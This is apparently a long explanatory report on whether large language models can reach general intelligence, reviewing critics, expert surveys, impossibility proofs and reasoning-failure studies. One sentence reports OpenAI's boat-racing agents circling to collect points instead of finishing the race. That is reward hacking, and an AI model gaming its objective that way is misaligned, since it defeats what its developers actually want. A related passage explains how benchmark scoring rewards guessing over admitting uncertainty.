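Joscha Bach's version of the objection is harder to answer, because he counts everything a model read in pretraining. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, suggests a partial answer, which is that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. Babies a few minutes old already prefer to look at face-like patterns. If evolution gives people a head start that nobody counts as experience, pretraining might be the model's equivalent. But the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, and the text used to train a large model takes up many thousands of times as much, so Bach's point about efficiency still holds.

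### Learning after training

Sutton wants an agent to learn from the consequences of its own actions for as long as it operates. An LLM instead learns mostly from what people have written, and then its developers freeze its weights. The forum essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, first published as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues that a large stock of slowly acquired skills is no substitute for learning quickly. Its author puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

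That claim is far too confident, partly because a model can learn quickly without changing its weights. It can pick up a rule from examples in its context window and use it for as long as the examples, or notes about them, stay there. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games this way. A harness can also save the notes to a file for the next task.

The main question is whether notes are good enough. In the 1970s, AI researchers tried to capture medical expertise by asking doctors for their rules and coding them by hand, but this missed whatever the doctors could not put into words. An agent that relies on notes may have a similar problem. It can write down that a supplier delivers late on Fridays, but much of what an experienced manager knows about suppliers is hard to write down. If Sutton is right, such an agent should improve less over months in a job than a new employee would, even if it starts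 out better.

Nobody has settled this, but some long-running experiments come close to testing it. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers. It concludes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and that the reason they do better on tidy work than on messy work is one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. An AI manager can fail for many reasons besides frozen weights, so these trials only weakly support Sutton. Still, the ability he asks for has not appeared in the standard method, and in mid-2026 *Transformer* still described LLM weights as "frozen in time".

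David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, founded a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that learns entirely from experience, without imitating human data. His 2017 program AlphaZero set a precedent by beating the leading chess engine, Stockfish, without studying human games. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Most work has none of these advantages. When OpenAI's researchers trained agents to race boats in a video game, the boats went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

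### Reliable abstraction

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do not reliably learn abstract rules. Someone who understands that adding zero changes nothing can apply this to a number they have never seen. A network trained on millions of sums may follow the rule for familiar numbers but break it for unusual ones. Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules that a program can apply to any input. This approach is called neurosymbolic AI. If he is right, a model's accuracy should drop when a problem's surface details change but its logic stays the same, and most experiments on reasoning errors test some version of this prediction. The New York models fit his description well, since they gave excellent directions without a coherent map.

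Astra's results weaken Marcus's claim that language models can't handle abstractions, but they also support his view that symbols are useful. In its shorthand, Astra expressed a game's mechanics as general rules, which it then applied correctly without a separate symbolic program. When it had a code interpreter, it wrote solvers and planners to do part of the work. That is a neural network using symbolic tools, which is close to what Marcus recommends. Reinforcement learning also combines neural networks with symbolic programs, because ordinary programs often check the model's answers during training.

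Many AI researchers shared Marcus's preference for hybrids, at least until recently. In the survey that accompanied the AAAI report, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Only slightly over 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and they did so before most of the progress in reasoning models.

Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, makes a related argument that a model with fixed weights can recombine what it knows but not produce truly new ideas. He compares an LLM to a very dense net that always has some small holes. His start-up, Unreasonable Labs, combines a language model with a symbolic system. The company says an engineer asked the system for a strong, flexible, light sheet, and it proposed a scaly lattice like a butterfly's wing, which worked. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same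 problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so the example doesn't show that the hybrid can invent anything an LLM can't.

### New ideas beyond scale

Sutskever helped start the age of scaling with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, so his doubts carry some weight. He now says that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers". If he is right, future leaps will come mainly from new methods, and bigger versions of the old ones will add less and less, though he does not reject neural networks or large training runs.

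This fits well with Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and with the latest report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which a panel of 12 experts published in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the best models costs too much. It expects progress to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. LLM developers already work on all of these, so the panel is not predicting that LLMs will be replaced. Its forecast is also consistent with the view of one of its members, Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that chatbots were already generally intelligent.

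Transformer, however, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, which suggests that even this oldest part of the method can still yield gains. Sutskever's claim is as hard to refute as the case for scaling, because he can count any successful new method as research. Safe Superintelligence, the company he co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had published no results when he made the claim.

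The large AI companies also allow that existing techniques may not be enough. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says these techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", but gives a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind today's LLMs, to study new designs.

### What the critics have at stake

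Several critics now run or advise companies that will do better if investors think LLMs are a dead end. The sums below come from Transformer.

| Company | Leading figure | Approach | Money raised | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict the effects of actions | Over $1 billion | No plans yet for revenue; the robot result came from LeCun's time at Meta |
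| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models | $1 billion in 2026 | Interactive video without a deep grasp of physics |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion | No product |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language model plus symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | The butterfly-wing design |

Even the chief executive of AMI Labs, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that every company would soon call itself a world-model company to attract funding. LeCun and Sutton held their views long before these start-ups existed, so money doesn't explain where the objections came from. But the incentive to attract funding is a reason to judge the alternatives by their results, and none of them can yet handle as wide a range of tasks as an ordinary chatbot.

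### What surveys of experts show

The most frequently cited evidence that researchers side with the critics is AAAI's survey, published in March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

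Fortune presented the result alongside LeCun's remark, apparently as support for him, but the question was only about scale. A researcher who expects a language model with better memory to become AGI could easily have answered "unlikely". The AAAI panel's list of gaps, as The Decoder summarises it, includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning and understanding of the physical world. Some of these gaps seem like ones that could be filled by adding to an LLM rather than abandoning it.

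Newer surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether the 76% has changed. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before Astra's release. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The survey had no question about whether scaling would be enough.

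Forecasts of AI's impact rose slightly between 2025 and 2026. On a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture, experts who answered in both years raised their average forecast for 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, went from 7.50 to 7.89. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had moved its AGI dates earlier in recent years, and that none was especially reliable.

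The experts may still be underestimating the pace. In the 2026 survey, their median forecast was that by the end of the year a model would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

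## Has anyone proved that language models cannot reach general intelligence?

Nobody has proved that language models cannot reach general intelligence. Researchers have proved limits on learning from data, on what a language model can compute in one pass, and on avoiding false answers. These results are much narrower than a proof that AGI is out of reach, though people sometimes cite them as one.

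### The case that human behaviour is too hard to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers, made the most ambitious attempt. Their 2024 paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if no method can solve it in time that grows only as a power of its size. They conclude that human-level AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that today's systems are at best "decoys".

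They accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages no real company has. The data on human behaviour are perfect, and she can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies this condition:

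Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits. Dr. Ingenia learns from pairs of situations and behaviours, drawn from a distribution D.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is therefore the success rate of a blind guess.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat guessing. It can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of n.

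This is a very low bar. If a person might do any of 10 things out of 1,000 possible ones, a blind guess is right 1% of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

The theorem is that no tractable method can do this. The proof is a reduction, showing that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver gets samples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and has to work out whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The solver is promised that one of the two is true.

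The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance follows from a theorem Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, which is roughly the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

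The reduction has five steps:

1. Suppose that a fast method M for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give M its samples, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples, and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. Even if M succeeds in only 1% of runs, the chance of at least one success in 500 runs is over 99%.
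5. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

This procedure almost always gives the right answer. If a perfect program exists, M will produce a program that beats chance in at least one run. If no short program can beat chance, M cannot produce one. Every step is fast, so the procedure would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. M therefore cannot exist unless fast algorithms that use random sampling can solve every problem in NP.

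### Human behaviour or any data at all

The gap is in step 2, as Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr. Ingenia needs a method, M, that learns from human behaviour, but the reduction trains M on samples from an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which has nothing to do with people. A method could work very well on human data and fail on these samples. The proof works only if M can learn "regardless of the distribution", a condition that appears in the paper's appendix. Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D both for human behaviour and for any distribution that a fast program can sample from, which makes the switch easy to miss.

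They proved that no fast method can learn every such distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this follows from standard assumptions. Cryptography provides a simple example, which *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) traces back to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. A pseudorandom function is a rule that is easy to compute with a secret key but looks random without it. By definition, no fast method can learn it from examples. People can't either, so this kind of failure isn't evidence that a machine lacks human-level ability.

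Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. Every step of the mathematics stays the same if you replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", the photograph collection that AlexNet became known for classifying in 2012. The proof would even imply that learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey is intractable. That task is trivial, so something must be wrong with the argument.

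Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, arguing that a real engineer's job is harder than that of their hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia. The result is not such a bound, because although they gave her perfect data and a low standard for success, they also made her job far harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution.

They also say that existing AI systems must fail to meet even their low standard. That is difficult to reconcile with pretraining, where Chinchilla predicted human-written web text far better than chance. By the scaling formula, it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%, while a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right far less than 0.1% of the time. However, web text is only one kind of human behaviour, and results from a single model cannot refute a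 theorem about growing n.

The proof might be repairable if human behaviour were varied enough to include the hard cases. With pen and paper, a person can in principle carry out any algorithm, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the written working, and that if they leave out both the working and the secret key, the task is impossible but no longer interesting. Any repair would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, the image networks of 2012 succeeded partly because their design suited natural images.

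Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown that AGI is inevitable. His reply was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem.

### From "NP-hard" to "practically impossible"

Even without the problem in step 2, NP-hardness would not show that a task is practically impossible. If P ≠ NP, the worst-case time needed to solve an NP-hard problem eventually outgrows every power of n. This doesn't determine the time needed for any particular n, such as the complexity of an ordinary human situation. Some cases of an NP-hard problem can also be easy. Guerzhoy gives the example of SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to a set of variables so that a list of conditions holds. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly when each condition involves only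 two variables.

A claim that the number of operations grows exponentially needs a stronger assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. The theorem still stands because P versus NP is open, and the refutation gives no faster way to solve AI-by-Learning. But it weakens the step from "NP-hard" to "astronomical", because the number of operations can grow faster than any power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, 2^n is about 10^30 when n is 100, while 2^√n is only 1,024 and doesn't reach 10^30 until n is 10,000. This is a smaller problem for van Rooij and colleagues than the one in step 2, since a proof about the wrong data would fail even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were true.

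Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also questions the assumption that P ≠ NP in this context. Evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that use language. If no tractable process can do that, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The argument is informal, and evolution took billions of years and a whole planet, so it doesn't show that engineers will succeed soon. But it is a good reason to doubt that making minds is intractable in general.

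### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many arguments against language models are about learning. LeCun's argument about world models is one of them, because a large enough network could represent a world model, but whether it can learn one from text is an open question. Other researchers set learning aside and study what a network could compute with the best possible weights.

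Almost all of today's LLMs are transformers, which process all the tokens of their input in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Each pass through the layers produces one new token. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps in a pass stays the same.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) extends earlier results showing that a transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates can take majority votes and whose size grows only as a power of the input length. The earlier results assume that the transformer's number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit, and that it stores its internal numbers with limited precision.

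A shuffling problem shows what this means. Five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and the model reads a list of instructions:

- Swap the first and second cups, which gives B A C D E.
- Swap the second and fifth cups, which gives B E C D A.
- Move the last cup to the front, which gives A B E C D.

The task is to follow a list of instructions for reordering five items, possibly thousands of instructions long, and give the final order. Mathematicians call this composing permutations of five elements. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that this problem is widely conjectured to lie outside TC0, but nobody has proved it. If the conjecture is right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve lists of every length in one pass.

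The problem becomes easy if the model can write down the order after each instruction. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next instruction, and the written text serves as a memory. This is called a chain of thought, and it is what reasoning models produce before they answer. How much it helps depends on its length:

| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
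|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little more |
| About n | The cup problem, and any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| Up to some power of n | Every problem in P |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last row is exact because a transformer with that many steps can solve every problem in P and no others, according to the summary of Merrill and Sabharwal's work in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). P includes most of the problems people solve with exact algorithms, from arithmetic to finding the shortest route. A transformer may therefore be able to solve a problem by writing out its work even if it can't solve it in one pass.

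Even the one-pass limit matters less for inputs of realistic length, because the theorem applies to lists of instructions that grow without limit. A network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20, so a model with enough layers for 20 rounds could in principle handle a million instructions in a single pass.

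The results on chain of thought don't prove that language models will become generally intelligent, either. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume that the model carries out each step correctly. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it will complete a thousand steps without an error only about 37% of the time. A real model also has a limited context window, so it can't write an unlimited number of steps unless a harness stores some of them elsewhere.

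### Why some false answers are unavoidable

Language models sometimes make plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) proves that no LLM can avoid them entirely. The paper represents the correct answers as a function, and a model hallucinates whenever its answer to an input differs from the function's. For any list of models that a computer can generate, there is some such function for which every model on the list hallucinates on at least one input. A stronger version of the theorem extends this to infinitely many inputs for every model.

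The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it looks like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

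The "correct" answers come from reversing the bold ones. Model 1 is then wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2 and model 3 about question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof repeats the reversal for each model on infinitely many questions.

The mathematics is sound, but the proof defines "truth" so that the models' answers are wrong, and this definition has nothing to do with facts such as the capital of France or the dose of a medicine. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives an especially clear example, in which every answer to the chosen question is correct except the one the model assigns the highest probability. If that answer were "I don't know", it would be the only wrong one.

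*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from such a proof that any LLM, however large or well trained, will always hallucinate on some queries. That is true of the constructed function, but the theorem doesn't show that anyone would ask these queries, or that their real answers match the function's. The function is also computable, so some program outside the list gets every answer right.

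A model can also be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still almost never be wrong in practice. Suppose it fails on every prompt longer than a trillion characters and answers all others correctly. There are infinitely many such prompts, but no user will ever see a mistake. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) similarly distinguishes the theorem from its practical meaning.

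*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful explanation of the errors that users see. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The paper argues that hallucinations begin in pretraining as ordinary classification errors, because a model that cannot tell false statements from true ones will sometimes produce false ones. The errors then persist because most benchmarks reward guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model with a 20% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If wrong answers were instead penalized one point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and "I don't know" would be the better answer.

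Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, rather than add separate tests for hallucination. OpenAI has an interest in an explanation that puts part of the blame on benchmarks, but the arithmetic holds regardless. Better scoring can change how often a model guesses when it should admit uncertainty. It would not give the model knowledge that it lacks, and a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would be honest but useless.

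None of this rules out human-level ability, because people make mistakes too. If human thinking is a form of computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume in their own proof, the rows of the table could be people instead of models, and the same argument would prove that every person must sometimes be wrong. Most definitions of AGI compare a system with people, not with an infallible machine. An occupational definition such as OpenAI's would still exclude a model that made too many mistakes to do most jobs. But that depends on how often the model is wrong, how serious its mistakes are and whether it can catch them, and diagonalisation doesn't establish any of these.

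## What have peer-reviewed studies of reasoning failures found?

Peer-reviewed studies have found many simple problems that language models get wrong, and others where a small change in wording turns a right answer into a wrong one. The best-known studies tested models that are now one to four years old. When researchers repeated the tests on newer models, or gave a model time to reason, the models usually made fewer errors, though some failures remain.

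*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys this research and passed peer review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It defines a reasoning failure as any response that departs significantly from logic, relevance or factual accuracy. This broad definition includes some plain errors of fact.

The survey sorts failures in two ways, by the type of reasoning involved and by the type of failure. Embodied reasoning concerns objects, space and action in the physical world. Non-embodied reasoning is either informal, meaning intuitive and social judgment, or formal, meaning logic, mathematics and code. Fundamental failures usually come from the architecture of LLMs and affect many kinds of task, while application-specific limitations appear in a particular domain. The third type of failure is a lack of robustness, which means that a model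 seems to do well but changes its answer when someone alters a detail that shouldn't matter.

| | Fundamental | Application-specific | Lack of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | Losing track of updated information | Misjudging what other people believe | A new verdict when someone rewords a moral dilemma |
| Formal | Miscounting; failing to reverse a learned fact | Failing on new kinds of word problem | A new answer when someone reorders the options |
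| Embodied | Gaps in common sense about objects | Planning actions a robot cannot perform | A new robot plan when someone rephrases the request |

The survey's categories overlap. It describes cognitive biases, for example, as fundamental failures that also show up as a lack of robustness. A catalogue of failures also cannot be used to measure how often models fail, because it leaves out the tasks they handle well. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature may over-represent some kinds of failure.

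### When is a failure fundamental?

Calling a reasoning failure "fundamental" means that it is widespread and that it comes from the architecture. Researchers can establish that a failure is widespread by testing many models on many tasks. Those tests don't show that the architecture causes it, because the failure could also come from something else that LLMs share, such as similar training text.

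The architecture is the network's design, not the weights it gets from training. The best evidence that the architecture causes a failure would be an experiment that trains two networks of different design on the same text with the same goal, and in which only one fails. The failure should also persist across changes in size, training and prompting. A proof could help too, like the one about what a transformer can compute in a single pass. If the same design succeeds after different training, or when the model has time to reason, the design did not rule out success.

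Much of the survey's evidence falls short of this. Song and colleagues attribute cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first, to three causes. Human writing contains the same biases, human raters reward them during training, and transformers use causal masking, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. Only causal masking is part of the architecture. On models' failure to combine two known facts, the survey cites researchers who traced the problem to particular attention modules in the middle layers and edited them. If changing the weights repairs a failure, the architecture already allowed the correct behaviour.

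Counting is a good test of the label "fundamental". The survey applies it to counting failures, says that reliable counting "remains elusive", and recommends changes to the architecture. Counting letters is awkward for an LLM because it receives a word as one or more tokens, not as individual letters. In a small experiment in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered each of five letter-counting questions 100 times with reasoning switched off and 100 times with it set high. They gave 2,410 correct answers out of 3,000 (80.3%) without reasoning and 2,980 (99.3%) with it.

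On one question, GPT-5.4 gave 0 correct answers out of 100 without reasoning and 100 out of 100 with it. Its architecture was the same in both settings, so the architecture could not have made the question impossible. Two Claude models answered every question correctly in both settings, so even the failure without reasoning isn't common to all LLMs. However, the test had only five questions, and developers may have trained their models on letter counting because it is a well-known weakness. Models could still fail on longer or more unusual counting tasks.

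### Facts learned in one direction

There is a stronger case that the reversal curse is fundamental. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could not then say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked about real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?"), but when given the parent (Mary Lee Pfeiffer), it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

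The usual explanation is that models are trained to predict text in one direction. A sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother's name trains a model to produce her name after his, but not his after hers. According to a study that Song and colleagues cite, BERT, an older transformer that learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, does not have this problem.

This comes close to the experiment described above, but BERT processes text in both directions and had a different training goal from the GPT models, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. Other researchers have reduced the failure by adding reversed sentences to the training text, which suggests that the cause is mainly what a model is trained on rather than a limit on what its network can represent.

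Training on reversed text may not cover every fact, and the survey cites an argument that scaling alone will not solve the problem. Most facts are rare, so a model may see them in only one direction, however much text it is trained on. But the failure is in recalling facts from training, and a model can answer the question in either direction if the sentence about Hawthorne is in the prompt.

The survey cites experiments on this from 2023 and 2024, which don't show how large the gap is in the models of late 2026. The survey calls the reversal trivial for humans, which is true of someone who has just read the sentence, but many people who know the name of a film star's mother would struggle to say who she is if they heard only her name.

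### Changed details in school mathematics

The most widely cited test of robustness is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers mostly at Apple. They presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading peer-reviewed conference. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template whose names and numbers a program could change. They made 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models. The study tests Marcus's prediction because only the surface details change between versions.

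In another version, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the smaller ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted them and answered 185.

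| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. Their results for new names and numbers only weakly support this, since GPT-4o's score hardly changed and o1-mini's rose slightly.

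Many of the smaller drops may also be noise. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, but the paper's main statistical test treated the score on the original questions as exact. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected to this in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*. Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that, on the critics' assumptions, the drops are not statistically significant, though they do not think extensive testing of this kind adds much to their main point.

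Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part of the study on 20 of the original models, all open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their analysis accounted for differences in difficulty between templates and found a significant change in accuracy in only 8 of the 20 models. They also found that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although the original paper had said the range did not increase significantly. After they controlled for this, the change in accuracy was no longer significant in four of those eight models.

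Eight significant results out of 20 is still far more than the average of one expected by chance. But the causes differed from model to model. The deficit of Microsoft's small model phi-2 disappeared when it wrote a program to do the sums, which suggests that the deficit came from poor arithmetic rather than poor understanding of the problems. In only two models was reliance on learned patterns the sole explanation that Długosz and colleagues could find for the results.

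The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which statistical noise cannot explain. GPT-4o's score fell by about 32 points. The lower scores could reflect a failure to recognize that the clauses were irrelevant or a sensible interpretation of what the questioner meant. One question in the study is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The official answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think it was relevant.

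*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, tested this explanation in March 2026. Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the investigators had Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones in the same style. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then answered them. On the full set, the drop in accuracy was almost the same as in the original study. The investigators then had GPT-5.5 remove every question whose extra clause might reasonably affect the answer. On the 117 of 945 questions that remained, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

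The GPT-4o result matters most because the post used the version from August 2024. The drop therefore disappeared because the questions had changed, not because the model had improved. This supports the view that the original test partly measured how models interpret ambiguous questions.

However, it doesn't fully vindicate the models. A filter that keeps only 12% of the questions may also remove the hardest fair ones, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a small effect. A second AI auditor kept 36% of the questions, which shows how uncertain it is which ones count as fair, although the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. The kiwi question also isn't very ambiguous. The original study gave some models eight worked examples in which the correct solution ignored an irrelevant clause. This should have made the questioner's intention clear, but Llama 3 8B did no better and a Phi-3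 model did slightly worse.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) later expanded the same 100 original problems into 4,473 questions and gave them to four models. The questions added different kinds of disturbance, at up to five levels of severity. Golsefid counted a model as collapsed when its accuracy fell below 80% of its own score on the undisturbed problems. Extra context made GPT-4o-mini collapse, but not Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weakness that Mirzadeh and colleagues found therefore varies a great deal between models.

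All four models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, shared two other weaknesses. Their performance collapsed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, and they did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem. They were much better at noticing that a question lacked essential information. Conflicting instructions partly test whom a model obeys, so the failures on impossible premises are clearer evidence of poor reasoning. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

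### Answers that are unlikely as text

Pretraining rewards likely text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) therefore predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

One of the tasks was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, one of the test messages is:

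*Gung'f bhe jnl bs gunaxvat naq jung jr onfr bhe jbex ba.*

The message decodes to "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on." "Thanking" is correct, though "thinking" would be more natural. A program that shifts each letter would get this right every time, while a model that relies on probability may write "thinking". GPT-4 sometimes ignored the message and produced a well-known saying instead, such as "We are what we repeatedly do."

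Ciphers suit this experiment because they let researchers separate difficulty from familiarity, as Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A shift of 12 is much rarer but no harder for someone who follows the rule. Researchers can also choose how likely or unlikely the message is.

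In the original study, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, retested the effect on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy was 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. Overall accuracy was much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap had not closed. The model also used more tokens to reach unlikely answers, which suggests that they were harder for it even when it got them right.

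The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. Earlier models were good at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words and much worse at using the second letters. O1-preview scored 100% on the first task and 99.9% on the second. The researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made some harder. When o1-preview had to sort words that all began with "i", it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

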